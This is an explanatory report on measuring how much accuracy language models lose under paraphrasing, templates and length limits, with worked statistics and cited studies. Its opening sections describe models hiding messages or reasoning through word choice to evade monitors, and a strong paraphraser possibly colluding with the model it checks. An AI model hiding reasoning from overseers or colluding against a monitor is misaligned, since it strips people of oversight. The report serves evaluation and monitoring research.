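# Measuring the task-performance cost of paraphrasing and output constraints

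## Why outputs are restricted and what the cost means

People who run language models often restrict the form of the output. They may have a second model reword each answer, require every answer to fit a template, or set a maximum length. They do this for several reasons, including one from AI safety research: limiting the freedom in the wording leaves less room for a hidden message. A restriction can also make the answer less useful. That loss is the cost of the restriction, and people need an estimate of it to judge whether the restriction is worth having.

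### How wording can carry a second message

Almost any meaning can be worded in many ways. "The shop shuts at six" and "closing time is 6 p.m." tell a customer the same thing, but someone who has agreed with the writer beforehand on what each wording stands for learns something more from the choice. Sending messages inside ordinary-looking text is called steganography. In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) raise the concern that when several phrasings would serve the user equally well, a language model could use its choice among them to store steps of its reasoning and draw on them later in the same text. The receiver could also be a different model.

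This matters to overseers because they check models partly by reading what the models write, often with another model as the monitor. A monitor without the code can read only the ordinary meaning. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) describe current models' ability to hide messages as nascent, but warn that a mature version could undermine such checks. They also explain that looking for suspicious text is a weak defence, because text with a hidden message can look entirely normal and strange text can come from harmless quirks of training. An advantage of restricting outputs is that the overseer can disrupt a hidden message without finding it.

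Information of this kind is measured in bits. A choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits, so two options carry 1 bit, four carry 2, and eight carry 3. If a sentence has eight wordings that a reader would accept as equally good, the choice among them can carry at most 3 bits, and ten such sentences can carry at most 30. The channel capacity of an output is the most information it could carry to a receiver who knows the code. The residual capacity is the capacity that remains after the output is restricted. Roger and Greenblatt, who tested rewording as a defence, reported their main result in bits per kilobyte of text.

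### One answer under three restrictions

Suppose a cellar holds 2,400 litres of water, and a pump removes 100 litres a minute while 20 litres a minute seep back in. Somebody asks a model how long it will take to empty the cellar. Here is one answer in free form and then under each restriction.

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Free form | The cellar holds 2,400 litres of water. The pump removes 100 litres a minute, but 20 litres seep back in, so the volume falls by 80 litres a minute and the cellar is dry after 30 minutes. |
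| Paraphrased | There are 2,400 litres of water in the cellar. Each minute the pump takes out 100 and another 20 come in, a net loss of 80, so half an hour of pumping will clear it. |
| Put into a template | `{"working": "2400 / (100 - 20) = 30", "answer": "30 minutes"}` |
| Cut to 20 words | The cellar holds 2,400 litres of water. The pump removes 100 litres a minute, but 20 litres seep back in |

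In paraphrasing, a second model, the paraphraser, is instructed to reword the text while keeping its meaning. This removes anything the first model's wording might have encoded, to the extent that the paraphraser chooses its own wording independently. Roger and Greenblatt wanted a paraphraser too weak to read a hidden message, since a model that cannot read the message is unlikely to preserve it. However, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that a weak paraphraser may miss things that matter, while a strong one might collude with the model it is meant to check.

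A template fixes the form of the answer. The example uses JSON, a notation that puts content into labelled fields so that other programs can read it reliably. The labels, their order and the punctuation are the same in every answer, so only the contents of the fields can vary. A template with a single field for a number leaves very little room for variation. Most templates in use have nothing to do with secrecy. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) note in *The Format Tax* that developers now routinely pass a model's output straight to other software, which cannot recover from a malformed answer. Their own templates for mathematics problems had one field for the reasoning and one for the answer, in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Much of the evidence on how much templates reduce task performance comes from similar work on making software reliable.

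A length limit leaves fewer words to choose, and it can do damage out of proportion to its size. In the example, the 17 words cut include the answer. Developers usually set limits in tokens, the units into which a model divides text. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token of English text averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. By that estimate, 20 words are about 27 tokens, and the full 37-word answer about the cellar is about 50. Different models divide the same text differently, so a limit of 50 tokens can be tighter on one model than on another.

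### What counts as the cost

The freeform baseline is the same model on the same tasks with no restriction on its output. The cost of a restriction is then a subtraction:

cost = performance under the freeform baseline − performance under the restriction

Lee and colleagues define what they call the format tax this way, and Roger and Greenblatt do the same for paraphrasing, subtracting performance after it from performance before it. Performance can be any score that suits the task. For mathematics, it is normally the share of problems answered correctly. For open-ended requests, which have no single correct answer, Roger and Greenblatt used the share of answers that a judging model preferred to a reference answer.

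When the score is a percentage, the cost is measured in percentage points. A model that solves 80 of 100 problems in free form and 74 under a template has a cost of 6 percentage points, but it has lost 7.5 per cent of its correct answers. For the same drop in points, this relative loss grows as the baseline falls, so a model that drops 6 points from a baseline of 30 loses 20 per cent of its correct answers.

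The cost is negative when the model does better under the restriction. This sometimes happens with templates, for instance when a required reasoning field stops a model from guessing.

The subtraction above leaves out delay and expense. Lee and colleagues estimate that a second pass to reformat each answer roughly doubles the tokens used, and Sheffield and colleagues expect frequent paraphrasing during reasoning to make generation much more expensive.

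### Restricting a finished answer and restricting the reasoning

A model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. Many current models use this by writing a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought or scratchpad, before they answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes how the model restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons paths that fail. The final answer draws on all of this, which is why a trace improves results on mathematics, programming and other work with many steps.

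The effect of a restriction depends heavily on its timing. A restriction that comes after the answer is finished can only damage the delivered text, because the model has already solved the problem or failed to. If the model knows about the restriction beforehand, or if it is applied while the model reasons, it can also change how well the model solves the problem. Each kind of restriction can take either form.

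| Restriction | After the answer is finished | Known beforehand, or during the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | A paraphraser rewrites the answer before delivery | A paraphraser rewrites the reasoning trace before the model answers or reasons further |
| Template | A second pass moves a freeform answer into the template (two-stage generation) | The prompt asks for the template, or software blocks every token that would break it (constrained decoding) |
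| Length limit | Software cuts the text at the limit | The prompt states the limit, or the model sees a countdown |

Damage to a finished answer is the simpler case, since anyone can check for it by comparing the two versions. Anwar and colleagues made this comparison with a paraphraser they had told to rewrite aggressively. In one summary it replaced an exact sum with "more than $11,000". In another it changed annual expenses to monthly ones without changing the number, an error by a factor of twelve. Similarly, a paraphraser might change "30 minutes" in the cellar answer to "under an hour", which is true but less useful. A paraphraser that sees the question could in principle also correct a mistake, but the score would then partly measure the paraphraser's ability to solve the problem.

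Telling a model about a restriction can help or hurt its performance. Given the cellar question and a limit of 20 words, a model might write: "Thirty minutes: the pump removes 100 litres a minute, 20 seep back, so 2,400 litres drain at 80 a minute." The warning helps here because the model puts the answer first, where the limit doesn't cut it off. On a harder problem, a model that does its working in the answer, with no separate trace, would lose the space for that working and might well get the answer wrong.

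Developers who use Claude can set either sort of limit. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an allowance that the model sees as a running countdown and uses to pace its work, and contrasts it with max_tokens, a setting that truncates the output. The countdown is advisory, so the model may overrun it. The max_tokens limit is strict, which can mislead anyone measuring how limits affect performance. The reasoning trace comes before the answer and counts toward the same maximum, so a low maximum can cut the model off without warning while it is still reasoning. The resulting score then reflects an interrupted attempt at the problem.

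Lee and colleagues attribute the extra burden of templates to the model having to produce sound reasoning and valid structure, such as JSON, in the same text. Two-stage generation separates these tasks, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy in their experiments. In the table, it moves the template from the right-hand column to the middle one.

Paraphrasing a trace is the most intrusive of these restrictions. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes using a separate model to rewrite the trace before the original model answers or continues reasoning. If the original model had been relying on something hidden in its own wording, its performance should fall, so researchers treat the drop as evidence about hidden reasoning as well as a drawback of the restriction. The evidence is ambiguous, however. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use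 their scratchpad like we do?* (2025) points out that an unfamiliar trace may distract a model, so performance can drop even when nothing is hidden.

The same Anthropic study prints traces next to their paraphrases, and one pair shows how much a small change of wording can matter. An early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had correctly worked out a trigonometric value, then stopped to check it, writing "Actually, hang on." Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased this as "This is wrong." The error would only mislead readers if the trace were already finished, but if the model were still reasoning, it would have to continue from a false statement about its own correct result.

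Sheffield and colleagues call a model paraphrase invariant if its behaviour and performance stay much the same when every intermediate trace goes through a paraphraser. They consider it unclear how far current models meet this standard. The performance loss probably depends on training. The *Roadmap* suggests that training a model with a paraphraser in place would push it to keep its reasoning in a form the paraphraser can follow, so the loss measured in a model trained without one may overstate the loss in a model trained with one.

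Which restriction an overseer needs depends on who might receive the hidden message. Restricting the finished text addresses messages to an outside reader of the answer and leaves the reasoning alone, but it does not stop a model from leaving messages for itself in its own trace. For example, according to Claude's documentation, the reasoning that users can read is a summary by a different model, and the model that does the thinking never receives it. The summary therefore cannot make Claude worse at the task or interrupt anything Claude might pass to itself. To interrupt such messages, an overseer has to restrict the trace while the model is still using it, and accept the risk that the model will solve fewer problems.

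## Setting up the comparison and scoring the answers

Researchers measure the performance loss from a restriction by comparing scores with and without it, but other factors can change either score. A model may answer the same question differently on a second attempt. A longer prompt can change the results whatever format it specifies, and a scoring program can fail to recognize a correct answer in an unfamiliar layout. Some of these effects have been as large as the loss researchers set out to measure, so the comparison has to exclude them or measure them separately.

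### The procedure

1. Fix the tasks. Choose the questions, prompts, model version, sampling settings, maximum output length and scoring rule before running anything, and decide how large a loss would be acceptable.
2. Run the freeform baseline and save every answer. The later steps need the result on each question as well as the total.
3. Run the restriction on the same questions, with the same model and settings, at about the same time. To test a restriction on finished answers, apply it to the saved baseline answers.
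4. Add controls: a repeat of the baseline, a prompt that requests the same content with no format rule, and a two-stage condition.
5. Score every answer by the same rule. Where possible, hide from the scorer which condition an answer came from.
6. Test the difference question by question and calculate an interval for it.
7. Report the cost with its interval, the numbers of answers lost and gained, and the share of cut-off or unreadable answers in each condition. Release the result for each question so that others can check the calculation.

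Steps 2 and 3 should differ only in the restriction, but it is easy to change something else by accident. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured how much accuracy an AI agent loses on ordinary conversations when it runs defences against memory poisoning, an attack that plants false text in the agent's notes. An earlier version of the study reported a 4.4-point loss from one defence, but the defended and undefended agents had used different models. Bhowmik then ran the defended agent's model without the defence and found that the change of model accounted for 2.9 of the 4.4 points. With the same model throughout, accuracy was 0.6 points higher with the defence than without it, a difference well within the noise. Someone testing a template could make the same mistake by switching to a model that supports constrained decoding for the restricted run only.

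Hosted models can also change between runs. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 hard mathematics problems with a long JSON template and recorded 93 per cent accuracy. Two later runs gave 60 and 63 per cent, while the model's scores in the other conditions held steady. Fan attributed the drop to a change in the provider's service and kept the original figure. But if that change reduced accuracy only for answers in the template, then using the template did lower accuracy on the later version. It is safest to alternate between the conditions during a single period and to record the dates.

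### Controls

A repeat run sends the baseline prompts again with nothing changed, so any difference between the two runs is ordinary variation. Some of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is, but some remains even at temperature zero. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that the text can change because of tiny rounding errors, which depend on the hardware, the software and the batch of requests processed together. Bhowmik ran the agent at temperature zero, and baseline accuracy on a single conversation still varied by up to 3 points between runs.

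Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AJAR*, used a repeat run to isolate the effect of wording. They studied systems that decide whether an AI agent may take a proposed action, and scored each system by the share of unnecessary actions it allowed, giving more weight to harmful ones. To test whether phrasing affected the score, they had a model reword every task description, and a checker rejected any rewrite that dropped a name, an amount or a file name. They also ran the original descriptions a second time to measure ordinary variation, then subtracted the score change in that run from the change in the rewording run. For a system called Permission Assistant, the score fell by 0.0145 after rewording and by 0.0193 in the repeat run, so the comparison showed no drop due to wording.

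This subtraction is only as reliable as the repeat run. For another system, AC4A, the score rose by 0.0472 after rewording and by 0.0251 on the repeat, so the estimated wording effect was 0.0221. In a third run by Sharma and colleagues, again with the original descriptions, the score fell by 0.0151. Using that run as the repeat would have given a wording effect of 0.0623, nearly three times as large. It is better to make several repeat runs, compare the restricted run with their average, and use their spread to judge how large a difference chance could produce.

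A condition that never takes effect doubles as a repeat run of the baseline. Two of the defences in Bhowmik's study never blocked anything, so testing the agent with either one was in effect running the undefended agent again. Accuracy in these runs was 0.7 and 0.8 points above the baseline overall, and 9 points above it on one conversation. A software-enforced length limit that no answer reaches would also work as a repeat run.

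The second control is for the length and content of the instructions. Fan's freeform prompt had 82 characters and the JSON prompt had 1,774, because the JSON template required a restatement of the problem, the known values, an approach, worked steps with checks, and a final answer. Fan therefore wrote a 1,280-character prompt that requested the same content in ordinary prose. The score difference between the freeform and prose prompts measures the effect of the extra instructions, and the difference between the prose and JSON prompts measures the effect of the format. For Claude Haiku 4.5, since superseded, the extra instructions accounted for 8 of the 36 points lost and the format for 28, although most of those 28 appear to come from truncation, discussed below.

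The third control is two-stage generation, in which one call answers the question and a second puts the answer into the template. If accuracy recovers, the loss came from reasoning and formatting at the same time. If it does not, something is going wrong when the answer is moved into the template. Lee and colleagues kept all mention of format out of the first call, which made it the same as the freeform baseline. Fan instead used a single 522-character prompt with a thinking phase and a formatting phase. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 58.3 per cent with that prompt and 53.0 per cent on its freeform baseline, but Fan acknowledges that the more elaborate prompt may itself have helped. Separate calls avoid this problem. Using the saved baseline answers as the first stage also removes the variation between runs.

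The second call can still raise scores. Several models in Lee and colleagues' experiments scored above the freeform baseline after reformatting. The second call included the task, so a model could have corrected mistakes as it copied, or the template may have made correct answers easier for the scoring program to find. Leaving the task out of the second call makes such corrections much less likely.

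### Comparing the answers question by question

Suppose a model answers 500 questions and gets 400 right in free form and 380 right under a restriction. Its accuracy is 4 percentage points lower under the restriction. A table of the individual results shows how many answers changed.

| | Right under the restriction | Wrong under the restriction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in free form | 360 | 40 | 400 |
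| Wrong in free form | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 380 | 120 | 500 |

The model lost 40 correct answers and gained 20. The other 440 questions had the same result both times and add nothing to the difference. With b for the answers lost, c for the answers gained and N for the number of questions, the cost and its standard error are:

cost = (b − c) / N = (40 − 20) / 500 = 0.04

standard error = √[(b + c)/N − ((b − c)/N)²] / √N = √(0.12 − 0.0016) / √500 ≈ 0.0154

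A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so here it runs from about 1.0 to 7.0 points.

Someone who had only the two totals would have to treat the runs as separate samples and add their variances:

standard error = √(0.80 × 0.20/500 + 0.76 × 0.24/500) ≈ 0.0262

That gives an interval from about −1.1 to 9.1 points, which includes zero, so the same data would seem compatible with no performance loss. The paired interval is narrower because hard questions are hard in both runs, and the subtraction removes that shared difficulty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing in general because it makes a comparison more sensitive without extra runs.

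In Bhowmik's study, baseline accuracy ranged from 48.5 to 80.0 per cent across the five conversations, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points, while the largest effect of any defence was 4.7 points. An unpaired comparison would have hidden effects this small. Bhowmik instead subtracted the baseline result from the defended result on each question, averaged the differences within each conversation, and then averaged the five conversations with equal weight so that a long conversation could not dominate the result.

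McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the questions whose result changed. If the restriction had no effect on accuracy, losses and gains would be equally likely, like heads and tails. The test statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 20² / 60 ≈ 6.7

Chance alone would produce a value this large about one time in a hundred (p ≈ 0.01). An exact version of the test calculates how often 60 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 40 to 20, and gives p ≈ 0.013. It matters when few answers change. The software library *evalci* (2026) uses it below 25 changed answers and gives an interval alongside the p-value. Kübler and colleagues prefer a one-sided exact test, which treats only losses as evidence and would give p ≈ 0.007 here. This test is more sensitive, but it suits only someone who decided beforehand to look for losses. Because templates sometimes raise accuracy, a two-sided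 test is the better default for measuring their effect.

A small net drop in accuracy can hide many changed answers. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared models with compressed versions of themselves, which store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, the two versions had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right. When testing a restriction, the count of changed answers means little without a repeat run to show how many would have changed anyway. Lee and colleagues found that about a quarter of the answers that were right in free form became wrong under a template, but they drew only one answer per question at temperature 1, so an unknown part of that figure is ordinary variation between runs.

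Extra runs reduce this variation without adding new questions. Bhowmik ran each condition three times and counted a question as right if at least two of the runs got it right, so the test still had one result per question. Related questions, such as several about the same document, provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Sharma and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole tasks when they calculated their intervals. Bhowmik's most cautious test treats each conversation as one observation, and with only five conversations its p-value could not fall below 0.0625, however large the effect.

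Testing many restrictions is likely to produce some false positives. Lee and colleagues made 144 comparisons on models with openly available weights. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about seven would have been significant by chance if templates had no effect, but they found 76. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows how to keep the pairing and correct for the number of comparisons when several models answer the same questions. The same approach works for one model under several restrictions.

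### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no cost"

Suppose the model had answered only 100 questions, getting 80 right in free form and 76 under the restriction, which turned 8 right answers wrong and 4 wrong answers right. The drop is still 4 points, but the exact McNemar test now gives p ≈ 0.39, and the interval runs from −2.7 to 10.7 points. Reporting no significant difference would be accurate, although the true drop could be 10 points. Bhowmik handles this well. The intervals extended between 2.4 and 4.6 points either side of the estimates, so Bhowmik claims no detectable drop at that resolution, which is weaker than claiming no drop.

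To show that a loss in task performance is small, a researcher needs a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that would not matter in practice. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives the formal test, which assumes that the new condition is unacceptably worse unless the data show otherwise. The researcher rejects that assumption if the upper end of the interval for the loss is below the margin.

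In the 500-question example, the upper end of the interval is 7.0 points. With a margin of 8 points, the restriction passes, even though its cost is real. With a margin of 5 points, it does not pass, but the cost could still be 5 points or less, so the researcher needs more questions. With a margin of half a point, the restriction fails outright because the whole interval lies above the margin.

A restriction can therefore make performance significantly worse and still be acceptable. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, provides a similar case. McNemar's test detected a difference between the two languages for four of the 12 models in the analysis, but none of those differences exceeded 4.8 points, and the margin was 10 points.

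The researcher has to set the margin before seeing the results, or they can choose one that the data happen to satisfy. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing it on something substantive, such as a service agreement or a known level of noise, rather than a round number. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses 2 points because that was the smallest difference its 2,000 test items could resolve, and advises a smaller margin where mistakes have serious consequences. A margin based on resolution reflects what the test can detect, which may not be what the user needs. An overseer deciding whether to paraphrase every answer should base the margin on how much accuracy they would give up for the added security.

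Smaller margins need many more questions. Singh gives a planning formula, in which d is the share of questions whose result changes between conditions and m is the margin, both as proportions:

questions needed = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

For a non-inferiority test at the 5 per cent level, this gives an 80 per cent chance of passing if the true cost is zero. Singh uses it for a two-sided test, which must also rule out a gain larger than the margin, so the chance of passing is nearer 60 per cent. In the example d is 0.12, so a margin of 5 points needs 297 questions, 2 points needs 1,855 and 1 point needs 7,420. If the true cost is 1 point and the margin is 2, the gap between them is only 1 point, so the test again needs about 7,420 questions.

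The formula does not include the difficulty of the questions. Singh found that compression changed 14 per cent of results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but only about 5 per cent on GPQA, a harder set of science questions. MMLU therefore needs nearly three times as many questions for the same margin. These rates come from compressed models and may not apply to restrictions, so a small pilot run is the best way to estimate d.

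Published work rarely meets this standard. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found that none had a margin stated in advance.

### Answers the scorer gets wrong

Scoring errors distort the comparison when they depend on the form of the answer, because the restriction changes that form. Errors that affect both conditions equally mostly cancel when one condition's score is subtracted from the other's.

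Many experiments score answers with a parser, a program that finds the final answer in the text and compares it with a reference. The parser's rules can affect the score more than the restriction being tested does. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three rules to the same outputs. It counted 1,159 correct answers with a rule that looked for a marked answer line, 1,192 with one that took the last number in the text, and only 720 with a looser rule, because that rule often picked up numbers from the working. Singh rescored one model's answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a different extraction rule, and accuracy on the same outputs rose from 23.2 to 56.6 per cent.

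Newer models have the same problem. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest on linguistics problems, the scoring program matched answers to references by position, so one missing or shifted line could invalidate a whole set of answers. Repairing superficial faults such as extra labels raised one Claude Opus score from 61.0 to 75.1. Scores for runs that were already clean did not change, so the original scoring had penalised only some models for layout.

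When Lee and colleagues used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems with open-ended answers, their parser rejected few correct answers in free form but many in templates, such as "10%" where the reference was 10, and "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" where the reference was 3,5,7. Separate parsers for each format could have made the scoring more lenient for some formats than others, so they replaced the parser with a judging model, GPT-5.4 nano, which decided whether each answer was mathematically equivalent to the reference. The average measured performance loss fell from 10.1 to 6.6 points, so the parser had accounted for about a third of the original figure.

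They also published counts of how the parser and the judge scored the same answers from ten models without constrained decoding. The percentages and performance losses below follow from those counts.

| Format | Correct by parser (%) | Correct by judge (%) | Cost by parser (points) | Cost by judge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free form | 80.3 | 83.5 | – | – |
| JSON | 74.4 | 78.7 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
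| XML | 74.8 | 79.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Markdown | 71.9 | 82.3 | 8.4 | 1.2 |
| LaTeX | 73.9 | 79.6 | 6.4 | 3.9 |

Of the four formats, Markdown appeared to reduce performance the most when the parser scored the answers, but the least when the judge scored them. The judge rejected an answer the parser had accepted in only about one case in a thousand.

Checking responses by hand can catch errors like these if the check covers each condition separately. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports a manual check of 500 responses, in which the parser extracted an answer from 98.7 per cent. Even with this good overall rate, the parser could handle one format badly. The study also excluded unreadable responses from its accuracy figures. In a comparison of restrictions, this would bias the result, because a restriction that made more answers unreadable would have its worst cases excluded.

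Truncated answers need similar care. With a maximum of 2,048 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the limit on 49 per cent of Fan's problems when using the long JSON template, but never in free form. Of the 49 truncated answers, 45 were marked wrong. When Fan raised the maximum to 8,192 tokens, accuracy under the template rose from 52.5 to 84.0 per cent, and the measured loss fell from 36.2 points to 4.7. The new score was also above the 80.7 per cent from the matched prose prompt, so the token limit probably caused most of the 28-point loss that had been attributed to the format using that control. Truncation does not explain every large loss, however. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, lost 28 points under the same template with no truncated answers.

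Whether to count truncated answers as wrong depends on what the measurement is for. If the deployed system will have a maximum of 2,048 tokens, its users will experience the full 36-point loss, but blaming that loss on JSON would lead developers to fix the wrong thing. Reporting the share of truncated answers in each condition, and running the test again with a higher maximum, will separate the effect of truncation from any effect of JSON. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, show a workable way to record such cases. They gave a model one more turn to state its answer if it reached the token limit or left out the answer line, and they also reported results without the answers from that extra turn. They kept every response in the total and recorded failed generations, refusals to answer and responses with no single answer separately.

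For open-ended tasks, a judging model usually replaces the parser. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) names two known biases in such judges, which score longer answers higher and also score their own writing higher. The first bias will overstate the performance lost to a length limit. The second may understate the performance lost to paraphrasing if the same model did the paraphrasing. Using a judge from a different developer helps with the second bias, and adding another judge gives some idea of how far the result depends on the choice of judge. Comparing the judge with human graders is also worthwhile, on a good number of answers. Bhowmik's judge agreed with hand grading on 23 of 24 answers, but with so few answers the 95 per cent interval for the agreement rate ran from 79 to 99.9 per cent.

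Judges may also score an answer lower because of its markup, the commands and symbols that a format adds to the text. To test for this when measuring the effect of LaTeX on writing quality, Lee and colleagues had the judge score each LaTeX answer both as written and with the markup removed. The scores were similar overall, so they concluded that the writing itself had become worse. For Qwen3 8B, however, removing the markup reduced the loss from 13.7 to 10.1 points, so part of that model's loss may come from the judge penalizing markup.

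Similarity scores can miss the errors that matter in a paraphrase, though they are convenient because they compare the new text directly with the original and need no reference answer. For example, if the original says "the cellar is dry after 30 minutes", a faulty paraphrase that says "the cellar is dry after 80 minutes" keeps six of the seven words, while the correct "half an hour of pumping will clear it" keeps none. A score based on shared words would rate the faulty version higher. Scores that compare meaning numerically penalize new wording less, but they can still rate two sentences that differ in one digit as almost identical.

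A better check is whether the paraphrase keeps the facts. Sharma and colleagues used a checker that rejected any rewrite that lost a name or an amount. It would catch the change from 30 to 80 minutes, but it would also reject "half an hour", so it suits paraphrasers told to copy figures exactly. Even then, it would miss the error Anwar and colleagues found, in which a paraphrase changed annual expenses to monthly ones but kept the number. Catching that kind of error requires asking questions whose answers depend on the units as well as the figures, and comparing the answers from the paraphrase with those from the original.

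## The cost of paraphrasing finished answers

When a paraphraser rewrites a finished answer, any loss comes from the rewriting. Most of the evidence is from experiments on human-written documents such as abstracts, news articles and medical reports. Models usually kept the subject and the main claims, but they often dropped figures and made cautious statements sound more certain.

### Checking a rewrite against the original

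Reviewers can check a rewrite by splitting the original into separate claims and looking for each one in the new version. A paraphraser can damage a claim by changing the fact itself, a number or its unit, a condition, or the degree of certainty. For example, if the original answer is "If the rain has stopped, the pump will probably clear the cellar in 30 minutes," a paraphraser could misstate what the pump will do, change the 30 minutes, drop the condition about the rain, or leave out "probably."

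| Damage | Faulty version | A question that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | If the rain has stopped, the pump will probably clear the garage in 30 minutes. | Which room will be dry? |
| Number | If the rain has stopped, the pump will probably clear the cellar in 13 minutes. | How long will it take? |
| Condition | The pump will probably clear the cellar in 30 minutes. | Does it matter if it is still raining? |
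| Certainty | If the rain has stopped, the pump will clear the cellar in 30 minutes. | Could it take longer than 30 minutes? |

The last two versions keep every name and number, so a program that only compares names and numbers would accept them.

In doubtful cases, the annotation guidelines in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) have annotators check whether any possible evidence could support one version but not the other. This test works well for facts, numbers and conditions, but the guidelines treat "consistently outperforms" and "arguably outperforms" as having the same meaning, so certainty needs a separate check.

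FActScore, a scoring method from 2023, splits a paraphrase into small claims and has a judging model compare each one with a trusted reference. This catches claims that the paraphraser altered or invented, but it misses omissions because it checks only the claims in the paraphrase. *PARSE* (Pai, 2026), a study of AI agents that read untrusted documents, gives an example from a company's annual report. The original sentence put a division's sales at $380.1 million, up $116.9 million in a year, and divided the increase between existing business and acquisitions. The paraphrase said only that the division "saw substantial revenue growth", driven by both. That is true, so it should score well on FActScore even though it omits every figure. A full check looks for the original's claims in the paraphrase to find omissions, and for the paraphrase's claims in the original to find additions.

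General similarity scores are a poor substitute for scores designed for each kind of document. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, wrote a separate scoring program for each of 52 kinds of document. The program for recipes reads the ingredients, quantities and units, so it treats 200 g and 0.2 kg of butter as the same but penalises a change from 200 g to 800 g. General measures, including scores given by GPT-5.4 as a judge, explained at most 25 per cent of the variation in these stricter scores.

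To measure how much paraphrasing reduces task performance, a reader or program has to do the same task with the original and the rewrite. A list of altered claims shows what went wrong, but not how much performance fell. The evaluator writes the questions from the original before seeing the rewrite and, if the reader is a model, includes a repeat run with the original. For a program that checks claims, the equivalent measure is the percentage of claims whose verdict changes after rewriting, which *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* calls the flip rate.

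### Lost figures and names

The largest set of measurements covers 23 model versions released between June 2023 and August 2026. To test software that detects AI-written text, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had each version rewrite 4,000 abstracts from the journal PNAS. They also measured how faithful the rewrites were. On average, the rewrites kept between 75 per cent (Llama 4 Maverick) and 90 per cent (Muse-Glimmer) of the numbers, and between 70 per cent (GPT-5.6 Terra) and 87 per cent (Qwen2.5) of the capitalised names and technical terms. Newer models were not reliably better. For example, Qwen2.5 dates from 2024 and GPT-5.6 Terra from 2026.

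The figures for numbers are too high because about a third of the abstracts contained no numbers and counted as perfect. Without those abstracts, the range is roughly 63 to 86 per cent. But the program also required an exact match, which lowered the figures. For example, it counted 0.37 as lost if the rewrite gave 37%.

Every model's rewrites averaged between 0.90 and 0.95 on a similarity score where two unrelated abstracts averaged 0.11. Even Llama 4 Maverick's rewrites, which had lost a quarter of the numbers, averaged in that range.

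Two people also compared 80 of the rewrites with the originals. Both noticed missing details, changed notation, and abbreviations without their definitions. An automatic check for names would not catch the missing definitions, because the abbreviations themselves are still there.

Each model first reduced the abstract to bullet points, then expanded them into a new abstract of no more than 250 words for the general reader. A paraphraser that works directly from the full text should lose less of the meaning. But Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when told to make only grammar edits.

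### Changes in certainty

A rewrite can keep every fact and still mislead readers about how well established those facts are. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by having five models paraphrase 397 single-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. GPT-5.4 mini, which was not told which version was the original, then judged which sounded more confident. It judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted no shift if it picked a different version each time.

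| Model | Scientific findings with a shift in certainty (%) | X-ray sentences with a shift in certainty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 25.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 31.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 38.3 |

Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Across all the rewriting tasks, which also included news writing and simplification for patients, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 8B were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. In one paraphrase, Claude Haiku 4.5 turned a finding that peer influence "appears to be" a significant factor in antibiotic decisions into a statement that colleagues' opinions heavily influence those decisions. GPT-5.4 nano was roughly balanced on scientific findings but raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it on X-ray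 sentences. Llama 3.3 70B was balanced on scientific findings and usually lowered certainty on X-ray sentences.

Larger models still changed the certainty of X-ray sentences when paraphrasing them. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 27.4 per cent of cases, barely less often than Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 did so in 19.0 per cent, less often than its nano version but more often than the mid-sized GPT-5.4 mini, at 11.1 per cent. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

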